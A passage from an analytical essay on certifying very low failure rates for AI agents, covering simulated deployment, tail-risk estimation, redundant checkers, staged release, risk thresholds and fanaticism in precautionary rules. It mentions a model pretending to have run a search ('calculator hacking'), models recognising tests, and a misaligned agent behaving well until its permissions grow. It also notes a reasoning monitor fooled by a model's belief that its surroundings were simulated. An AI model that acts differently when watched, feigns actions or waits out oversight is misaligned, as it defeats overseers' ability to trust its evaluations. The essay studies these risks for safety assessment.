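Suppose one real action in a million involves a kind of input the testers left out, and the agent fails on 1 in 100 of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 1 in 100 million, a hundred times the limit, no matter how many trials it has passed.

OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2.

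Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real environment. Those differences are harder to remove for agents, which act on outside systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. A simulation can also be too small to catch rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

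A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognizing tests doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in them, but a model that did could pass any number of tests. If the agent behaved well whenever it recognized a test, and it recognized 99% of them, only 300 million of the 30 billion trials would be informative, and the bound would be 1 in 100 million. Simulated deployments help because GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

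Random trials can put an upper limit on the share of inputs that cause a failure, but not on a persistent attacker's chance of success. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

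To estimate an attacker's chance of success, testers have to treat a whole attack as one trial. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 independent failed attacks, each by people as skilled and persistent as the real attackers, which few developers could arrange.

### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl's proposed certification scheme relies mainly on a tool called RoMA, which is designed to get more information from each trial than a pass or a fail. For a program that recognizes images, RoMA makes many small random changes to a picture and records the program's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, testers can calculate the chance of an error even if they never saw one.

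Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact count. The method is much less reliable for very rare errors, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve far beyond the data. A score at least six standard deviations above the average has about a 1-in-a-billion chance under a bell curve, but about a 1-in-38,000 chance under a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the centre.

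When a language model's input contains random typing errors, its scores often do not follow a bell curve. In one such experiment, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the aviation limit of 1 in a billion, which Levy and Perl adopt in their example of an automatic braking system.

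To certify a whole category, such as pictures of pedestrians, a companion tool averages the results for many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence with n pictures, it is

√(4.6/2n)

With 10,000 pictures, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 takes 2.3 million pictures, and 1 in a billion would take about 2 billion billion. Counting failures instead would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same confidence. As described, the method can support a failure rate of perhaps 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 across a category, if the bell curve fits, the inputs stay within the certified range and nobody is attacking. The braking example illustrates the procedure but includes no measured failure rate.

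### Measuring and forecasting rare failures

Testers can also make failures more common and then correct for this. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, collected its answers, and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, 10–20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing needs.

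*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) similarly concentrates its tests on inputs likely to cause errors. It measures error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of about 1%. Concentrating the tests greatly reduces the number needed, but an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is still a million times the agent's limit.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long answer, then very long answers have a probability of 1 in 100. Repeating this with longer and longer answers makes it possible to estimate the probability of rare events with as few as 200 tests. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are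 for comparing models, not for estimating how often a failure will occur in real use. The choice of inputs matters, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

Anthropic researchers tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). They estimated the probability p that each query would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, and converted p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score fell roughly in a straight line as the score rose. They fitted a line to the top ten scores and extended it to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

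One study used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across a wider range of settings. The study did not cover attackers who adapt or real inputs that differ from the test inputs.

Later work shows how much the second omission matters. The forecast depends on the line staying straight and on the test including the kinds of input that will turn out to be most dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in an example they chose to illustrate a large error. Angell and colleagues had more success forecasting average and worst-case harm on queries outside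 their test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models to make the forecasts accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. This is promising for developers who can change the model, though they would still need to check it on kinds of input missing from the training.

In principle, a test of 10 million queries could support a rate of 1 in 10 billion if the forecast can extend to 1,000 times the size of the test. But Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against simulated deployments of at most 500,000 queries. Errors by a factor of ten are common even at that scale, so a developer should want a forecast at least ten times below the limit.

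### Redundancy and formal proof

A second safeguard can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the agent attempts a catastrophic action once in 100,000 actions, and a separate checker misses 1 in 100,000 of those attempts. The combined rate is then one catastrophe in 10 billion actions. By the rule of three, testing each rate separately takes 300,000 trials without a failure, or 600,000 in total, while testing the combined rate directly would take 30 billion. The two separate bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.

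The checker has to be tested on cases in which the agent has already failed. If the agent fails once in 100,000 actions, collecting 300,000 natural failures would take 30 billion actions, which is the number the developer was trying to avoid. Testers therefore have to force failures, as Srivastava did with forbidden refunds, and assume that these resemble natural ones. If 1 in 1,000 natural failures had a cause that also made the checker miss the failure, the agent and checker would both fail at least once in 100 million actions. Anthropic's reasoning monitor had this kind of weakness when it accepted a model's mistaken belief that its surroundings were simulated.

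*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) discusses a self-driving car design with a doer, a checker and a fallback. Separating these parts makes each one easier to test, but developers still need separate evidence that the parts fail independently.

Formal proof can show more because it covers every input in a class, including those an attacker would choose. Researchers have proved safety properties of small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. But the proofs require access to the network's weights. Because the computation also grows quickly with the network's size, Levy and Perl put the limit at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a modern language model has.

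A developer can still prove properties of a simpler program around the model. Suppose the payment server runs a short program that rejects any refund above $100. An engineer can prove that it does so whatever the model requests. The proof supports a failure rate of practically zero for that one property, as long as the hardware works and the agent has no other way to send money. The property must also capture the harm people care about, because an agent could send 10,000 wrong refunds of $99 without breaking the rule.

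### Staged release

Aircraft regulators face a similar gap between testing and use. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), an aircraft type might make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but only 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests can't show that the type will be safe for its whole life, but the regulator initially needs confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet. If those flights go well, they become evidence for the next six months of a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* credits Bishop and colleagues with a formal version of this reasoning for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

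The argument needs some initial confidence that the system has no catastrophic fault. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure of this. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that the system gets through its first year anyway. After a clean first year, the chance of a second clean year with the same amount of use is

(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x)

The engineers do not know x, so they use about 0.49, the value that gives the lowest chance of a clean second year. That chance is therefore at least 97.4%. It would be at least 92.7% if the second stage involved ten times as much use. For the agent, a 2.6% chance of failure in the next year would be acceptable only if the failure cost less than about $38 billion.

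Most of that assurance comes from the initial 90%, which is hard to justify for a neural network because engineers can't inspect one as they would ordinary code. The next stage must also resemble the last one. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car has completed 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from an earlier setting raises confidence in the car only from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and more experience in the earlier setting would add little.

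Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that developers may not be able to remove this uncertainty before release. They would allow a car onto the road if its expected safety is acceptable and its maker can rely on feedback to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly. This is close to the expected-loss approach, as long as society can bear the early failures.

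### What companies and researchers do now

Some researchers want limits on AI systems to be based directly on expected harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and adjust for how people can get the model. The estimate can be higher for openly published weights than for access through a company's servers, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights.

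They consider this workable for cyberattacks, though most of their inputs are illustrative guesses. Their source for the baseline puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised a $500 billion cost by 0.2% would add $1 billion a year in expected harm, an increase nobody could detect in the total. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to set any numerical limit. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of estimating harm.

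Companies mostly use capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold but has no number. According to Anterola and colleagues, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 has no cyber threshold.

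There are good reasons to base thresholds on capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but also warns that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety. To know whether the safeguards a threshold triggers are good enough, a company still needs an estimate of how often they fail.

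Company policies rarely set a clear limit on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none expressed that limit as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give an acceptable probability for it.

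No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass the safeguards. The review covers written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse. It includes Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best commitment from its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make much of the improvement without new science.

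### Is an untestable requirement a ban?

A developer might object that a limit of 1 in 10 billion amounts to a ban. If nobody can show that any system meets it, a regulator who insists on proof will never approve one, and society will lose the benefits of systems that are safe.

The objection is partly right about the standard of proof, because a 95% upper bound is stricter than an expected-loss calculation requires. If testers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, their average estimate after n clean trials is about 1/n, rather than the bound's 3/n. Then 10 billion trials would be enough to reach break-even, and good evidence from similar systems could reduce the number further. Even so, 10 billion trials would take 1,000 years at the agent's normal pace.

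A better reply is that the developer can change the required rate. The limit is so strict because a single failure could cost $1 trillion and nobody could undo it. The agent brings $100 in benefits per action, so its break-even rate is $100 divided by the expected loss from a failure. Limits on its permissions reduce that loss, and so does the ability to correct failures:

| Largest possible loss | Break-even rate per action | Clean trials needed | Clean trials needed if people correct 99% of failures |
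|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 300 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 |

With a $100 million cap, the agent could complete the trials in less than four months at its normal pace. Showing that people can correct 99% of failures would take about 300 realistic failures, all of them corrected.

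Limits on permissions usually also reduce the benefits. If the $100 million cap cut the agent's benefit from $100 to $10 per action, the break-even rate would be 1 in 10 million and the trials would take three years. Using the agent less often doesn't raise the break-even rate per action, because the benefits fall in proportion to the risk. But it limits the total damage while people gather evidence, so pilots can be useful.

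The developer could then raise the cap in stages. After a year of 10 million actions without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 3.3 million, which supports a cap of $333 million. Ten such years would support a cap of $3.3 billion. If 1,000 companies used the agent at the same rate, they could complete 30 billion actions in three years. Raising the cap this way works only if people notice when the agent attempts something harmful and the cap prevents the harm, and if the agent would fail no more often with greater powers. A misaligned agent might behave well until the cap was high enough to make misbehaviour worthwhile.

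The objection is strongest for steps that nobody can limit or reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Publication would remove any cap on permissions, so a strict limit might amount to a ban until better evidence arrived. A regulator who wants such a ban should defend it openly by comparing the expected loss from publishing with the benefits people would lose.

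## Checking the argument for hidden worst-case reasoning

A regulator can write out an expected-loss calculation and still rely on worst-case reasoning, for example by treating any catastrophe that could happen as likely enough to matter. One way to check for this is to change the inputs and see whether the requirement changes.

### The relaxation test

A requirement based on expected loss should loosen when a catastrophe becomes less likely, less severe or easier to reverse, while one based on maximin stays the same as long as the catastrophe is possible and is still the worst outcome.

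In the hospital example, deploying now gains $40 million this year, then gains $100 million or loses $500 million next year. In millions of dollars, the two rules compare as follows:

| Case | Deploy now | Wait a year to learn | Better on average | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of danger | 80 | 90 | Wait | Wait |
| The chance falls to 1% | 134 | 99 | Deploy | Wait |
| The loss falls to $300 million | 100 | 90 | Deploy | Wait |
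| Removal works half the time | 105 | 90 | Deploy | Wait |

Waiting is better on average only if the chance of danger is above 8%. At 1%, a company that waits gives up $35 million on average. Under maximin, it would wait even if the chance were one in a billion, because deploying now could lead to a net loss of $460 million and waiting carries no risk of a loss. It could deploy under maximin only if the loss fell below $40 million or removal were certain to work.

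We can test a real proposal by asking its proponents what evidence would lead them to loosen it. The JCSS limits for buildings pass, since they vary with the consequences of a collapse and the cost of preventing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits also pass, despite their worst-case criterion, because the cap rises when harm is less likely. A rule that blocks a system until its developer proves that no catastrophe can happen would fail.

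Fixed rules need more careful checking. The FAA's rule against single failures that could cause a catastrophe looks like maximin, but it passes the check if the FAA would relax it once the data on failure rates were good enough.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The 8% threshold is the $40 million gain from early deployment divided by the $500 million loss, so it shrinks as the loss grows. It is 0.8% for a loss of $5 billion, 1 in 25,000 for $1 trillion and 1 in 25 million for $1 quadrillion. It has no lowest value, so someone who can describe a large enough loss can justify waiting however speculative the danger is. In principle, the requirement would still relax if the probability fell far enough, but nobody could tell whether it had, because no evidence can distinguish a chance of 1 in 10^15 from one of 1 in 10^20.

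The extreme case is Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. A stranger demands money and threatens an astronomical punishment if the victim refuses. The victim is almost sure the threat is empty, but the punishment is so large that paying has the higher expected value.

Philosophers call the general view behind this reasoning "fanaticism." *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) defines it as the view that people must give up any sure good for a tiny probability of a sufficiently greater one, and accept a sure harm to avoid a tiny probability of a sufficiently worse one.

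Replacing maximin with expected loss does not solve the problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), which is about choosing between rival ethical theories, describes fanaticism as too much sensitivity to the stakes and too little to the probabilities. It finds both maximin and the expected-value rule vulnerable to it. The dismal theorem is the limiting case, because when the expected loss is infinite, any probability above zero decides the matter.

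### Replies and their costs

One reply is to use a bounded utility function, which limits how bad an outcome can count as being. If the hospital company treated every loss above $1 trillion as exactly $1 trillion, its threshold would never fall below 1 in 25,000. But it would then have no reason to prefer a $1 trillion catastrophe to one ten times as large. A smoother limit would give it only a very weak reason.

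In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad outcomes can be, because additional years of suffering do not seem to matter less when there have already been many. They also show that limits on value make decisions depend on irrelevant facts. For example, if happy lives in remote galaxies long ago had brought the total value of the world near its upper limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value.

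A second reply, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, is to ignore very small probabilities. But people can divide almost any risk into pieces small enough to ignore. The AI agent's break-even rate of 1 catastrophe in 10 billion actions is far below a cut-off of one in a million, yet over 10 million actions it adds up to a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Lewis (2023) gives an everyday example in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. Crossing a road without looking might carry a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Doing so once a day for 70 years would carry almost a one-in-five chance.

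Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. If the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, reducing the chance of human extinction from 1 in 20,000 to zero counts for almost nothing, while an equal reduction from 50% to 49.995% counts in full. Tarsney argues that most real decisions involve a small change to a substantial risk, so tail discounting often gives the same answer as ordinary expected value.

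A rule that ignored small changes of every kind would have a worse problem. Someone who always accepts a sure $1 in exchange for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss, however large, would accept 1,000 such bargains, even if each cost them $1,001 in a different one of 1,000 equally likely situations. They would collect $1,000 and be certain to lose $1,001. Tarsney proves more generally that, under a few weak assumptions, anyone who always prefers a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability will have circular preferences.

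Tarsney suggests that people may have no settled preference in such cases, as long as their choices fit together over time. He does not conclude that they must be fanatical. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts fanaticism because he thinks avoiding it has worse implications, including rankings that depend on events in ancient Egypt. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reply in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*.

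Another proposal keeps most ordinary expected-value reasoning and drops the extreme cases. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that when people are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, many gambles with a higher expected value also dominate their alternatives, but gambles that depend on sufficiently tiny chances of extreme results may not. A regulator who finds this convincing can use expected loss for a 1% risk without having to pay the mugger. However, how small a probability is too small depends on the background uncertainty, so the theory does not supply a cut-off that a regulation could easily adopt.

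In practice, it also matters where a probability comes from. A commenter on Lewis's post argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance deserves its full weight if it comes from good astronomical data on asteroids, whereas an invented one could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agrees that the evidence matters but prefers to lower a speculative estimate by a stated amount and then take the result at face value. Other people can then see the size of the discount and dispute it.

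### When the case for robust AI depends on tiny probabilities

Most of the calculations for the hospital system and the AI agent do not depend on very small probabilities. The hospital company waits because of a 10% chance of danger, and the agent starts with a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe a year. Lewis points out that people routinely guard against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 without anyone accusing them of falling for Pascal's mugging. For example, pilots train for engine failures, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight-hours.

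But a high risk of catastrophe is not enough to answer the objection. Thornley (2026) explains why in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging, because paying will almost certainly make no difference.

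A regulator should therefore ask how much the requirement would reduce the risk. Cutting the agent's yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 lowers it by almost one percentage point, which is far from tiny. One more test by a single engineer may change the risk by less than one in a billion, but the regulator is deciding about all the tests together. Thornley thinks that even individuals have a reasonable chance of influencing how AI goes, since many of them are only a few introductions away from the people in charge.

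The argument depends on tiny probabilities if most of its force comes from astronomical stakes. Tarsney cites Bostrom's estimate that a future civilization could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. If that estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would still save 10^30 lives on average. If the case for a requirement depends on this calculation, it is open to the objections raised against fanaticism.

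A regulator can test a requirement for hidden worst-case reasoning by leaving out future generations and any danger with a total probability below one in a million, then checking whether the requirement is still justified. Jones's case for spending on AI safety passes this test because it uses a 1% risk and counts only people alive today. A requirement that fails may still be right, but its supporters should say openly that they are relying on a contested view about tiny probabilities or the far future.

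### From "possible" to "likely enough to matter"

People can easily mistake a proof that catastrophe is possible for evidence that it is likely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove such a result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers check that an AI's values are close to human values, then let the AI reshape the world with ever greater power. A proxy is any set of values that passes this check, and it is catastrophic if pursuing it eventually brings about the outcome people value least.

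Their simplest example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If the check allows disagreement about a quarter of the settings, this AI passes and then causes a crash. A junction with 30 switches would have more than a billion settings, so an AI could pass a check that allowed disagreement about only one in a billion and still prefer the worst setting.

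In a second model, where the world varies continuously, no check of this type, however strict, rules out every catastrophic proxy. The proof constructs a proxy by taking human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. An AI with this proxy agrees with people almost everywhere but ranks the worst state highest.

The theorem does not show how often training would produce such a spike. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy in their proof as not particularly natural. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior over the values that training might produce. Training seems to favour simple functions, but a prior based on simplicity can make a given function as likely or unlikely as one wishes, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

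The theorem is compatible with a 10% chance of danger, at which the hospital company should wait, and with a one-in-a-billion chance, at which it should deploy. Cross and colleagues end by hoping for techniques that prevent "the possibility – however small – of a valueless future". That is a reasonable research aim, but requiring it for deployment would fail the relaxation test.

The existence of a possible failure is stronger evidence that it will occur when an attacker is searching for it. Training is not a search for catastrophic values, so we can't infer that it is likely to produce them just because it could, without further evidence.

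Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further by stating conditions under which catastrophe follows. They consider an AI that pursues a fixed objective and judges its actions only by their outcomes. Under their conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough, because describing a safe one would take an impractical amount of information. A regulator who accepts the proof still has to estimate how likely a real system is to meet the conditions. If that chance is 5%, and catastrophe is certain when the conditions hold, the probability of catastrophe to use is 5%. The paper also proves that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, so the requirement could be looser for a less capable system.

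### Three other errors

An analyst can count irreversibility twice, for example by adding quasi-option value to a calculation that already includes the option to wait and learn. One sign of this mistake is that the claimed advantage of waiting is larger than the entire expected loss it could avoid. The analyst should be able to point to the one place where irreversibility enters the calculation. If the loss estimate already assumes that nobody can remove the system, the permanence of the damage is not a reason to double it.

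Another mistake is to call every failure irreversible. Nobody can change the past, so every failure is irreversible in a trivial sense, but so is every year that patients spend without a useful system. Writers make this mistake when they call both a badly formatted report and the release of a model's weights "irreversible" without estimating how often people could limit the damage in time. For the AI agent, assuming that people can correct no failures when they can correct 90% makes the break-even failure rate ten times too strict.

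The third error is to choose a probability because it supports a conclusion already reached. Suppose a regulator who wants to delay the hospital system estimates a 10% chance of danger, just above the 8% threshold. The company then shows that early deployment would gain $60 million instead of $40 million, which raises the threshold to 12%, and the regulator raises the estimate to 15%. The larger gain is not evidence of greater danger, so the regulator should not have changed the estimate. A company that lowers its estimate whenever the threshold falls makes the same mistake. Both can guard against it by recording the estimate and the evidence for it before anyone calculates the threshold.

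### A rule based on the costs of both errors

The precautionary principle comes in more than 20 versions, some of which are compatible with expected-loss reasoning. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, builds a rule from the weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. The rule compares two expected costs:

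(chance the system is harmless × cost of mistakenly blocking it) / (chance it is harmful × cost of mistakenly allowing it)

A regulator should block the system if this ratio is small enough, allow it if the ratio is large enough, and monitor it in between.

Kaivanto insists that the regulator first specify what "blocking" means, because the cost of a mistake depends on it. In the hospital example, blocking a harmless system for a year costs $40 million, and allowing a dangerous one costs $460 million after subtracting the first year's gain. At a 10% chance of danger, the ratio of the expected cost of wrongly blocking to that of wrongly allowing is 36/46, or about 0.8. A permanent ban on a harmless system would cost $140 million, which raises the ratio to about 2.7. If the regulator has no useful test, blocking is justified only when the ratio is below 1, so a one-year delay is justified and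 a permanent ban is not. At a 1% chance of danger, the ratio for the one-year delay is 8.6 and the regulator should allow the system, so the rule passes the relaxation test.

When a test is available, the regulator should usually look at the result before deciding. How lopsided the costs must be to justify acting without it depends on how well the test separates harmful systems from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this by the gap between their average scores, in standard deviations. If "acting without it" means that the result would change the decision for a harmless or a harmful system at most about 0.4% of the time, Kaivanto's formulas give these limits:

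| Gap between average scores | Block without waiting if the ratio is below | Allow without waiting if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless test) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 1,500 |

At a ratio of 0.8, even a weak test is worth consulting. The table may also help explain why people who distrust the science tend towards extremes. Someone who thinks every test is useless has no middle range in which a test is worth consulting, so a small difference in how they see the costs can move them from allowing a system to blocking it.

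Option value enters Kaivanto's rule only once, as part of the cost of mistakenly allowing a harmful system. In the hospital example, the $460 million already includes option value, because a company that waited could still have avoided the loss. The rule can also support blocking a system when there is nothing more to learn and the option value is zero.

The rule depends on the same uncertain probabilities and losses as any other expected-loss calculation, so it cannot settle a dispute about them. It excludes stronger versions of the precautionary principle. One would block an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur", which demands complete certainty. Kaivanto argues that such versions treat some harms as infinitely bad, so that no benefit could outweigh them. Some advocates of innovation make the opposite mistake when they treat any obstacle to a new technology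 as unacceptable, whatever harm the technology might do.
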